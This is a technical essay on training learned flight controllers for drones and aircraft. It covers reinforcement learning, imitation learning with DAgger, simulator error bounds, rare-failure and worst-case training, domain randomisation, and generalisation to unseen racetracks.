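# Learned flight-control agents: repeated training, performance in unfamiliar and adversarial conditions, and the standards for safe use

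## How a flight controller is learned from repeated data collection

A flight controller turns an aircraft's sensor readings into commands for its motors or control surfaces. Engineers have traditionally written the rules by hand, using equations that describe how the aircraft moves. A learned flight controller replaces some of those rules with a neural network, a function with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by running the network through a very large number of flights, nearly all simulated.

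Engineers can improve a learned flight controller by flying it, recording what happens, correcting the simulator or adding training examples, retraining it, and flying it again. They repeat this to raise the controller's score, but the score measures performance only in the conditions that training covered. Aircraft in service may also face a stronger wind, a failing motor, or an opponent trying to bring them down. A high score may not predict safety in those conditions.

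### Three layers of control

Flight control has roughly three layers. The lowest, stabilisation, holds the aircraft at a commanded attitude or rate of rotation, making corrections hundreds of times a second. The middle layer, steering, calculates the thrust and rotation needed to follow a path. The top layer chooses manoeuvres, such as turning towards an opponent or breaking off, and each choice may last several seconds.

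Many learned controllers steer the aircraft and leave stabilisation to older methods. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. Swift's network outputs a total thrust and a rate of rotation about each axis, which a conventional PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller converts into motor signals. The PID controller bases its corrections on the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The network follows no precomputed path, so Swift needs no separate path planner. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same division on a palm-sized drone, with the network running on an external computer and the PID controller on board.

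Networks have since learned to handle stabilisation too. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) replaces the PID controller with a network of three 64-neuron layers that sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. In April 2025 the system beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. It still depends on separate software to estimate the drone's position from camera images. *SkyDreamer* (2025) instead uses a single learned system to turn camera pixels into motor commands.

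Much of the work on the top layer remains in simulation. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, trained a network for two-against-two combat between simulated F-16s. The network outputs a heading and an airspeed, holds them for about five seconds, and leaves the flying to the simulator's ordinary flight model. Hand-written rules still handle collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) also uses a network for lower-level control. Beneath the combat strategy, this second network moves the simulated aircraft's aileron, elevator and rudder.

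The layer a network occupies matters for safety. If a network in the top layer picks a poor heading, the stabiliser below it still keeps the aircraft upright, but a network that drives the motors directly has no stabiliser below it to correct its errors.

### Policy, reward, episode, training distribution

For example, a drone may have to hold a height of 50 metres in gusty wind. At each instant, its sensors measure its *state*, which consists of its height, vertical speed and tilt. The *policy* is the function, here a neural network, that turns this state into an *action*, which is an amount of thrust. The *reward* is a number that grades each instant. It might be zero at exactly 50 metres and more negative the further the drone strays, with a large deduction for hitting the ground. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, lasting perhaps thirty seconds, or less if the drone crashes.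 The *simulator* is the program that computes the next state from the current state and action, including the effect of gusts.

Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for the policy that collects the most reward. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, define the goal as the largest expected sum of discounted rewards, which one can write as

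$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\;\middle|\;\pi\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over episodes, which depends heavily on which episodes are included. Before each episode, the simulator draws the wind, the starting position, and sometimes the battery level from ranges the engineers chose. Those ranges, and how often each condition occurs within them, make up the *training distribution*.

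If the simulated gusts range from 0 to 8 metres per second, a policy that handles all of them gets a perfect score in simulation, even if it would crash the drone in a gust of 12. If gusts near 8 metres per second occur in only one episode in ten thousand, failing in all of those episodes barely lowers the policy's score.

The ranges in published work are often specific. In *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the drone performs a stunt at a point that moves at 0 to 2 metres per second during training. For most of their networks, Bahnam and colleagues varied most of the simulated drone's physical properties, such as drag and motor strength, by 40 to 50 per cent. Engineers call this deliberate variation *domain randomisation*. They hope that the real drone, whatever its exact properties, falls somewhere inside the range.

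### Three ways of collecting data again and again

"Repeated data collection" can mean three procedures, and a claim that it improved a controller is hard to judge without knowing which procedure the developers used.

Most of the data comes from trial and error inside the simulator. The policy flies a batch of episodes, and a second network, the critic, predicts how much reward should follow from each state. The training program then adjusts the policy's weights so that actions that led to more reward than predicted become more likely and those that led to less become less likely. The updated policy flies the next batch. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind Swift, also discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. Kaufmann and colleagues rewarded progress towards the next gate, a camera pointed at that gate and smooth commands, and deducted five points for a crash.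 They ran 100 simulated drones in parallel, in episodes of 1,500 steps, for a total of 100 million steps. This training, equivalent to about 67,000 full-length episodes, took 50 minutes on one workstation. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that a policy trained on billions of simulated missions then flew the X-62A, a modified F-16.

Simulated data is easy to collect, but it contains the simulator's errors. If the simulated propellers produce slightly too much lift, they do so in all 100 million steps, and the policy adapts to that extra lift. The resulting drop in performance on a real aircraft is called the *sim-to-real gap*.

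Real flights can narrow this gap by correcting the simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues had the simulator-trained policy fly the real track three times, about 50 seconds of flight, while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's actual position. They compared the recordings with the accelerations that the simulator predicted and the positions that the drone's own sensors reported. From the differences they built *residual models*, which are corrections added to the simulator. The acceleration correction averages the errors from the five most similar recorded moments. The sensor errors were more random, so the team used a statistical model (a Gaussian process) to generate a new, plausible error pattern for each simulated flight. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

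The team also tried a second round, in which they flew the retrained policy, measured the remaining differences, corrected for them and retrained it. This made almost no difference. In simulation, the two versions' lap times differed by 0.02 seconds and their distances from the gate centres by 9 centimetres, so one correction was enough for that track and drone. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the errors they modelled depend on the environment, the platform, the track and the sensors. The second set of flights varied none of these, so the result doesn't show that the policy had nothing left to learn about flying.

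The remaining procedure uses a teacher instead of a reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a network learns to reproduce a pilot's recorded commands. Dantas and colleagues did this with 30 recordings of a Brazilian Air Force pilot flying a diving attack in an F-16 simulator, always from the same starting point. Their best network accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the pilot's commands on recordings held back from training.

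That figure overstates how well the network flies, because it compares commands only in states the pilot reached. When the network flies, its small errors add up and carry the aircraft into states missing from the recordings. In the altitude task, a competent teacher keeps the drone between 49 and 51 metres. The network lets it sink to 44, and the recordings contain no example of how much thrust to use there.

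The usual remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The current policy flies, and a teacher (a human, or a program with better information) labels every state the policy reached with the command the teacher would have given. Engineers add these labelled states to the training set, retrain the policy, and fly it again to find its next mistakes. After a few rounds, the training set covers the states that the policy itself reaches.

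DAgger cannot easily produce a policy better than its teacher, though. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Imitation for Vision-Based Agile Flight* (2024) compared a policy trained with DAgger to one trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, using 10 million samples for each. On a real drone, the second policy flew faster laps and made smaller errors at the gates.

### Frozen policies and policies that go on learning

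In most projects, training stops before the aircraft enters service. Engineers copy the weights on board and don't change them in operation, which makes the controller a *frozen policy*. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases its approach on the distinction between "learned AI", which stays fixed in operation, and "learning AI", which keeps changing. A manufacturer may record flights in service and train an improved version on them, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. Learning AI has no stable version to examine, and the FAA treats its assurance as a research topic.

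Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, point out that a fixed policy cannot adapt as batteries drain, hardware wears and winds change, so its operators have to fly with wide safety margins. Their own drone instead keeps learning as it flies. It corrects its simulator by fitting a residual model to its most recent movements, simulates short stretches of flight from its current position, adjusts the policy on these, and flies the course faster as its tracking allows. In about 100 seconds of flight, its top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second. The controller had changed since takeoff, so a test of the earlier version would have been weak evidence about the later one.

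### Unseen conditions and adversaries

An *unseen condition* is one absent from training, such as a new course, a stronger wind or a broken propeller. It can also be simply the moment after a training episode would have ended. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a small fixed-wing drone learned to hit a target, and every training episode ended at contact. The target in the real flights was virtual, so the drone passed through it and kept flying. In three of six flights against a stationary target, it then swung round aggressively to bring the target back into view.

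An adversary poses a different problem from weather because it can choose the conditions the drone faces. Suppose one pattern of gusts makes the altitude-holding drone crash, and weather produces that pattern once in 100,000 flights. For many purposes, that crash rate is tolerable. But an opponent who discovers the pattern and can reproduce it, with the wake of another aircraft or with false sensor signals, can crash the drone every time. Performance against an opponent should therefore be judged by the worst result among the conditions the opponent can create, rather than by the average over the conditions that weather produces. No amount of ordinary flying measures that worst result. Training against an opponent helps only to the extent that the opponent's behavior varies. Dantas and colleagues warn that their opponent followed fixed rules, so their policy may have adapted to one predictable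 enemy.

### How rare a failure has to be

Civil aviation has long set numerical limits on how often failures may occur. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large passenger and cargo aircraft, sorts failures into five classes by the severity of their effects, and failures with more severe effects must be rarer.

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
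|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

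The last row is the source of the familiar target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The target goes back to work on Concorde in the 1960s, when British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. This gave a limit of one per ten million flight hours for all catastrophic system failures together. They later assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them. The one-in-a-billion target therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, and the FAA adds that it is not a goal for the overall accident rate. Meeting the target is also not sufficient, because no single failure may lead to catastrophe, with very narrow exceptions, and a favourable calculation does not count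 if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The FAA suggests that one of the lower development assurance levels (grades of rigour in design and testing) may be enough for small drones, even where a fault could lead to loss of control.

Failures this rare barely change a training score. If each hour of flight scores 1 when the aircraft survives and 0 when it crashes, a policy that meets the target of one crash per billion hours averages 0.999999999, and one that crashes a thousand times as often averages 0.999999.

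## What theory says about more data and unseen conditions

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest average reward, so an event that barely changes the average barely changes the policy. To see this, split the average by condition:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_c p(c)\, J_c(\pi)$$

Here $c$ is a condition, such as calm air, a strong gust or a failing motor. The weight $p(c)$ is the share of training episodes in which the simulator produces that condition, and $J_c(\pi)$ is the average reward of the policy $\pi$ in those episodes. A condition absent from training has $p(c) = 0$, so its term drops out of the sum and the policy's behavior in that condition does not affect its score.

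### A fault in one episode out of 100,000

Training prepares a policy little better for rare conditions than for absent ones. Suppose the altitude-holding drone scores 100 when it flies well and 0 when it crashes, and that a motor loses half its thrust in one episode out of 100,000. A policy that crashes every time this happens still averages 99.999, compared with 100 for a policy that always survives. If being able to survive the fault lowers the score in ordinary flight by more than 0.001 points, the policy that crashes gets the higher average.

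The fault may also never occur during training. Swift, the racing drone, trained for the equivalent of about 67,000 full-length episodes. A fault this rare occurs 0.67 times on average in a run of that length, and there is a 51 per cent chance that it doesn't occur at all.

Correcting the fault with a larger crash penalty would be difficult. Each crash would need a penalty of 100,000 points to lower the average score by even one point. Nearly every batch of episodes would contain no such crash, and the rare batch that did would produce a huge, erratic training signal.

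Engineers can instead make the simulator produce the fault more often. *FIRE* (2022) describes this for a network of computer servers that occasionally fail. Its training program samples failures more often than they really occur, then weights each one by its true probability divided by its sampled probability. If the drone's motor had a true failure rate of one in 100,000 episodes but failed in one out of ten during training, each training episode with a failure would get a weight of 0.0001. A run of 67,000 episodes would contain about 6,700 faults to learn from.

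The weights restore the original average, though, and in that average surviving the fault is still worth only 0.001 points. An engineer who wants survival to count for more has to drop the weights, which means training the drone as if motors failed on every tenth flight. That may well be the right choice, but it is a decision about what to optimise, which no amount of data can settle. Training for a fault also requires someone to have thought of it. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) partly removes that requirement by treating the environment as an adversary that searches for rare failures, but the search covers only events that the simulator can produce.

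### Why copying a pilot goes wrong

Behaviour cloning has a related weakness because the recordings cover only the states the pilot visited. Small errors can carry the aircraft out of those states, and Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* how quickly errors can then accumulate.

Take a flight of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. On the states that the teacher visits, the network picks a different command from the teacher with probability $\varepsilon$. If $C$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the network and $\pi^*$ the teacher, then

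$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because the network has $T$ opportunities to make its first mistake, each with probability $\varepsilon$, and that mistake can lead to a cost of up to $T$. After the mistake, the network may be somewhere the recordings don't cover, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$.

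### The bound for DAgger

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger to avoid error that can grow with the square of the flight's length. The first round is ordinary cloning. In each later round the policy flies, the teacher labels the states it reached with the actions the teacher would take, and the training program fits a new policy to all the data collected so far. In some versions the teacher still flies a share of the steps, which shrinks each round. After the last round, engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

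With enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon + \text{a constant}$$

The new factor $u$, the recovery cost, is the most that one wrong command can add to the cost of the rest of the flight if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The proof compares flights in which the policy hands over to the teacher at step $t$ with flights in which it hands over one step later. The extra step adds at most $u$ to the cost, and only when the policy and teacher disagree, which happens with probability $\varepsilon$. Summing over $T$ steps gives the bound $uT\varepsilon$.

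For a flight of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.0001, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100 and $T\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The highest possible cost is 1,000, so the cloned network could lose the equivalent of a tenth of the flight. The DAgger policy could lose a tenth of one step, before multiplying by the recovery factor $u$. If a wrong command takes ten steps to correct, $u$ is 10 and the DAgger figure rises to 1. If it can ruin the whole flight, $u$ is 1,000 and the DAgger figure is 100, the same as the cloned network's. For a drone at 50 metres, $u$ is probably small. Just above the ground, one bad command may leave too little height for any teacher to recover, and DAgger then loses its advantage.

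The two values of $\varepsilon$ aren't quite comparable either. For cloning, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the teacher's states. For DAgger, it is the error rate on the states that the learned policies reached, which are more varied and may be harder to fit. A network with an error rate of 0.0001 on a pilot's recordings may have a higher one on data that includes its own near-crashes.

Ross and colleagues tested both methods on a kart-racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. More laps from the human expert did not improve the cloned controller, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. Each round of DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images, and after 15 rounds its controller never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings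 never included a player pressed up against one.

### What DAgger assumes

The most demanding assumption is that a teacher can label every state the policy visits with the right command. A human pilot would have to do this for an aircraft that the policy is flying badly, possibly hundreds of times a second, without feeling how the aircraft responds. In practice, the teacher is often a program with access to the simulator's exact state, but it must also be able to give the right command in those states. For example, it can't supply correct labels for landing a drone on three motors if nobody knows how to do that.

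The policy must also be able to fit the labels, since $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best policy available. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl-shaped error surface with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't have such a surface, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them and the bound is only a guide.

The theorem is also a poor guide to the number of flights needed. With a limited number of flights per round, it requires on the order of $T^2$ rounds, which is a million for a 1,000-step flight. The kart needed 15 rounds. The mathematics is therefore much more useful for explaining why DAgger helps than for predicting how much data a particular aircraft needs.

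### Whether the teacher has to be asked again

Later work has disputed how much it helps to keep querying the teacher. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the squared growth came from how people trained and analysed cloning. They assume that the teacher always gives the same command in the same state and that the network can represent the teacher exactly. If training then minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises the network more heavily the less probability it gave to the teacher's command, the gap between the network's performance and the teacher's grows only in proportion to $T$ for a given number of recorded flights. Foster and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no method that keeps querying the teacher can do better.

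That result depends on matching the teacher's commands exactly, which is feasible when the commands are moves in a board game. Thrust is continuous, so a network that is off by a thousandth of a newton has not matched it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) presents control problems in which the system settles down by itself after a disturbance, yet any smooth, deterministic policy learned from recordings alone has an error in flight that grows with the number of steps, $T$, at least as fast as $1.05^T$ times its training error, up to a ceiling. The multiplier is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

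Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when a system can be unstable by itself, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in every case. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart using the recordings. A controller that steadies one destabilises the other, so any controller the learner chooses will be wrong for at least one of them.

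The layer of control a network occupies affects the stability of the system it commands. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, point out that a low-level controller that tracks commanded positions makes that system stable. A controller that tracks only rates of rotation, like Swift's, gives less protection, because a small constant error in the rate builds up into a large tilt.

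According to both papers, cloning also works without further input from the expert if the recordings are spread widely enough around the intended path. Zhang and colleagues get that spread by adding random noise to the expert's commands during recording, so the expert has to keep correcting small disturbances. This did about as well as DAgger-style methods on one simulated running robot, and it was more reliable on a simulated humanoid because DAgger's early policies fell over and collected poor data.

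A learner needs examples of recovery from the states its own errors lead to. DAgger, which repeats training, is only one of the methods that provide them, so repetition isn't essential. None of these methods provides examples from conditions far from those states. For instance, adding a little random noise to a pilot's commands in calm air produces no recordings of a 12-metre-per-second gust.

### How simulator errors add up

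Most learned flight controllers train on rewards in a simulator, so they depend more on the simulator's accuracy than on a teacher's labels. The simulation lemma bounds how far a policy's score in the simulator can differ from its score in reality.

The lemma needs a measure of simulator error. For any state and action, both the simulator and the real world assign a probability to each possible next state. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. This sum is the distance in the $L_1$ norm, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap at all). Let $\delta$ be its largest value over all states and actions. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma for a flight of $T$ steps, which, when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator computes them correctly, becomes

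$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\delta\, T(T-1)}{4}$$

where $V$ is the policy's expected total reward in reality and $\hat V$ its expected total in the simulator. Like the bound for cloning, it grows with the square of the flight's length.

If the simulator misplaces one ten-thousandth of the probability at each step, $\delta$ is 0.0002. Over 1,000 steps the two scores can then differ by at most $0.0002 \times 1{,}000 \times 999 / 4$, or about 50 points out of a possible 1,000. Lobel and Parr also derive an exact limit, which here is 48 points. If a policy was optimised in the simulator, its real score can fall short of the best possible one by up to twice the exact limit, about 97 points, because its simulated score may be too high and the best policy's too low.

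Those figures are good, but they assume a very accurate simulator. If the simulator misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step of a 1,000-step flight, the lemma allows a difference of 4,995 points, which is more than the maximum score and so sets no limit. The exact formula gives a limit of 900 points, so even a simulator that is 99 per cent right at every step provides almost no guarantee about the flight.

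The choice of norm also matters. Suppose a simulator predicts with certainty that the drone will be at 50.000 metres, when it is certain to be at 50.001 metres. The two distributions don't overlap, so the $L_1$ distance between them is 2, the same as if the prediction were wrong by 50 metres. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) suggests that continuous systems are often better served by distances such as the Wasserstein metric, which accounts for how far apart the states are.

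### Real flights correct the simulator only near the states flown

Engineers can reduce $\delta$ by flying the real aircraft and correcting the simulator, for instance with residual models. But the lemma uses the largest error over all states and actions, and no flight programme covers all of them. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that a bound on this maximum is hard to achieve or even to assess.

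They also present a version that uses the average error over the states where the data came from. It has an extra term for the difference between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data:

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_m} + \frac{2\sqrt2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}$$

Rewards again lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. Here $\varepsilon_m$ is the average simulator error, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the largest difference between the two policies' choices in any state. Both are KL divergences, which measure how much one probability distribution differs from another.

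More flights with the old policy reduce $\varepsilon_m$ but do not change $\varepsilon_\pi$. With a discount of 0.99, the highest possible total reward is 100, and the policy-difference term alone exceeds 100 unless $\varepsilon_\pi$ is below about 0.0000125. The guarantee is therefore informative only if the retrained policy gives almost the same commands as the policy that collected the data, but retraining is meant to change those commands.

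Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on lost performance that grows in proportion to a ratio. For any state and action, this is the share of time a policy spends there divided by the share of the training data that comes from there, and the bound uses the largest such ratio. If a policy spends 1 per cent of its time in steep banked turns, which make up 0.01 per cent of the data, the ratio is at least 100. If the data contain no steep turns, the ratio is infinite.

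Training tends to make this worse. Where data are thin, the simulator will underestimate some dangers and overestimate others. The optimiser cannot distinguish an underestimated danger from a real opportunity, so it favours policies that fly into regions where the simulator underestimates the danger. Dann and colleagues describe the same effect, in which a simulator with 99 per cent average accuracy can still be wrong about one crucial transition, and a policy can learn to visit that transition repeatedly.

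As a remedy, Ross and Bagnell propose applying DAgger to the simulator. In each round, half the new data comes from flying the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's flights. They tested this on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and to fly a circling manoeuvre with its nose pointing inwards. The repeated method performed well with all three sources of exploration they tried. In the hovering task, fitting the model to data from a single source worked well for only one of the three. Because the "real" helicopter was also a program, the experiment tests the logic of the method but provides little evidence about actual aerodynamics.

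Repeated collection removes the mismatch between the data and the states the learned policy visits. The bound still includes a ratio that measures the same mismatch for any policy it is compared with. For example, if the best way to survive a motor failure is a rapid spin, and neither the expert nor any of the learned policies ever spun, the method is not guaranteed to find it.

### Training for the average and training for the worst case

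Another response is to change the objective. Engineers choose a set $U$ of conditions and look for the policy whose worst result within the set is as good as possible:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{c \in U} \; J_c(\pi)$$

*Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as optimising over a family of transition models to get reliable behaviour under the worst one. The objective no longer includes the probabilities $p(c)$, so a fault that occurs in one episode out of 100,000 counts in full as long as the family includes it.

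Suppose the drone with the weak motor, described earlier, can survive the fault only by always keeping some thrust in reserve, which lowers its ordinary score from 100 to 98. Average-case training selects the policy without the reserve (99.999 against 98), while worst-case training selects the policy with it (98 against 0). The two policies have equal averages only when the fault occurs in one episode out of fifty. Domain randomisation still averages over the conditions it samples, so it does not by itself ensure that training selects the policy with the reserve.

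More computation doesn't close the gap between the two objectives. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares them on three small decision problems. In two of the three, the planner that optimised its reference model chose the risky controller at every computing budget tested. Its worst-case reward per step was −2, −1 and 0.1 on the three problems, while the best achievable values were 0, −0.075 and 0.4.

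The amount of ordinary performance lost to robustness varies a good deal. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) measured it on random control problems with linear dynamics. With five state variables, the robust controller lowered the worst-case cost by 0.227 and raised the ordinary cost by 0.090. With two, one setting lowered the worst-case cost by 0.080 and raised the ordinary cost by only 0.008. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) found large worst-case savings with no substantial ordinary loss, though in problems only two steps long. The benefit of robustness depends on how bad conditions get. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) tested controllers on a simulated pendulum whose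 motor reversed direction at random. Robust and ordinary controllers scored about the same when the reversal probability was 5 per cent or less, but at 25 per cent the robust ones were ahead by more than 120 points.

None of these systems is an aircraft, and the figures don't transfer to one. They do suggest that engineers should measure how much ordinary performance is lost by making a system robust before assuming that the loss is large or small. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the engineer set the largest acceptable loss of ordinary performance, for example 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and train for robustness within that limit.

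The hard part is choosing what to include in $U$. If the set stops at gusts of 8 metres per second, a worst-case policy has no stronger guarantee at 12 than an average-case one. If it includes every gust ever recorded, the safest policy may be not to fly. An opponent makes the choice harder, since the set then has to include tactics nobody has used yet.

### Where the guarantees stop

Within their assumptions, these results support collecting data repeatedly. DAgger reduces errors in the states a policy reaches through its own mistakes, and real flights make the simulator's score more trustworthy along the paths flown. For a condition outside the data and outside $U$, the bounds become infinite or do not apply.

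A policy can still work in conditions where its bound is infinite. Policies often work somewhat beyond their training range, because the physics changes gradually and the network's commands usually do too. Suppose two policies both hold an altitude of 50 metres perfectly in every gust up to 8 metres per second, but one crashes at 9 and the other copes until 15. They have the same training score and the same error on every recorded state, and they would satisfy every bound above equally well. The network's design, its random starting weights and the order of the episodes may affect which policy a training run produces. Someone has to fly both policies in stronger wind to tell them apart.

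## Simulation experiments on conditions absent from training

Simulation is the cheapest way to test how a policy behaves outside its training range, because a crash destroys no aircraft and engineers can repeat the same gust many times. Some policies crash on the first lap of a new racetrack, while others cope with winds and faults that were absent from their training. Differences in training time explain little of this variation.

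### Domain randomisation

*Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes the standard form of domain randomisation, in which engineers set a minimum and maximum for each varied parameter. At the start of every episode, the simulator picks a new value for each parameter uniformly from its range. The policy usually doesn't receive these values, so it has to find commands that work across the ranges. According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), a policy trained this way will work on the real aircraft if the ranges include that aircraft's true values.

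Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, tested this on two racing drones, a 3-inch and a 5-inch model. They measured each drone's properties and trained policies with those properties varied by 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. They also trained one general policy over ranges wide enough to include both drones. These are the results for the policies that flew the 3-inch drone:

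| Variation in training | Gates passed in 12 seconds, simulated | Gates passed in 12 seconds, real | Crashes on the simulated 5-inch drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5–7 | 100% |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 100% |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 100% |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 99.8% |
| General policy | 42 | 31 | 1.2% |

The policy trained without parameter variation earned the highest reward in simulation but failed on the real drone. Training with 10 per cent variation corrected this failure, but even 30 per cent did not help on the other drone. The thrust parameter is 14.3 for the small drone and 27.1 for the large one, and raising 14.3 by 30 per cent gives only 18.6. The general policy was trained on values from 10 to 30, a range that includes both drones. Its success is good evidence that randomisation works within that range, but does not show whether the policy would work on a drone outside it.

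Policies can also perform poorly near the limits of the conditions they were trained on. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning step-level dynamic soaring in shear flow*, trained a simulated glider to reach targets at any angle from 0 to 180 degrees to the wind. When they drew the training angles evenly from that range, success near its two ends fell below 40 per cent. They then widened the range to −20 to 200 degrees, so that the old end points had training examples on both sides, and success rose above 95 per cent throughout. An engineer who needs a drone to survive gusts of 8 metres per second should probably train it on somewhat stronger gusts.

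### Adapting the conditions to the policy

A very wide range also has a drawback, because a policy that has just begun training learns little from conditions in which it cannot keep flying. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced a remedy called automatic domain randomisation. The training program fixes one parameter at the edge of its current range and measures the policy's performance there. It widens the range if average performance is above a high threshold and narrows it if the average is below a low one. For example, a drone that copes well with gusts of exactly 8 metres per second, the current maximum, would next train on gusts of up to 9.

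Racetracks are harder to vary in this way, since each one is defined by the position and direction of every gate. In *Environment as Policy*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained a second policy to redesign the tracks. All 100 simulated tracks start as the same eight-gate oval, and the racing policy trains on them for 100 rounds. The second policy then receives the layout of each track and the drone's error at each gate. It can move a gate by up to a metre along each horizontal axis and 20 centimetres vertically, and turn it by up to 6 degrees. It earns the most reward for tracks that are harder than half of the current set but not among the hardest tenth. The racing policy trains on the new tracks, and the cycle repeats.

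The resulting policy finished all six of Wang and colleagues' unseen tracks, while a policy trained on randomly moved gates finished two. It also flew a track on which two gates slid back and forth at 0.6 metres per second, although no gate had moved in training. Its success rate fell from 100 to 31 per cent when the gates' speed rose to 0.75 metres per second.

### One policy for forty racetracks

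*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of familiar and unseen tracks. The University of Zurich team tested policies on 40 tracks absent from training, with 25 simulated runs per track from slightly different starting points.

Specialist policies, each trained on a single track as Swift was, had a success rate of 0.0 per cent. A policy trained with the method of Wang and colleagues reached 2.4 per cent, even with its thrust limited to improve its chances. The new generalist policy reached 69.8 per cent when given the drone's exact state and 60.8 per cent when working from images. The image version still received the drone's attitude, velocity and rotation rates, and the simulator drew the next gate brighter than the ones after it, a cue that a real camera would not supply.

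The 2.4 per cent also helps in judging the earlier perfect score on six tracks. *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had reported a 97.4 per cent success rate on 1,000 randomly generated tracks, years before either paper. Success rates on "unseen tracks" depend so heavily on which tracks the researchers chose that figures from different papers are hardly comparable.

The generalist's training tracks come from a generator that works in five steps:

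1. It picks random points inside a box, keeping them a minimum horizontal distance apart.
2. It fits a smooth closed curve, called a B-spline, to the points.
3. It places gates at equal distances along the curve, each facing along it.
4. It checks that the gates are far enough apart and inside the box.
5. If any check fails, it discards the track and starts again.

If a program places gates completely at random, many of the tracks are impossible to fly or are of little use for training the policy. Every track that passes screening has at least one smooth path through all its gates.

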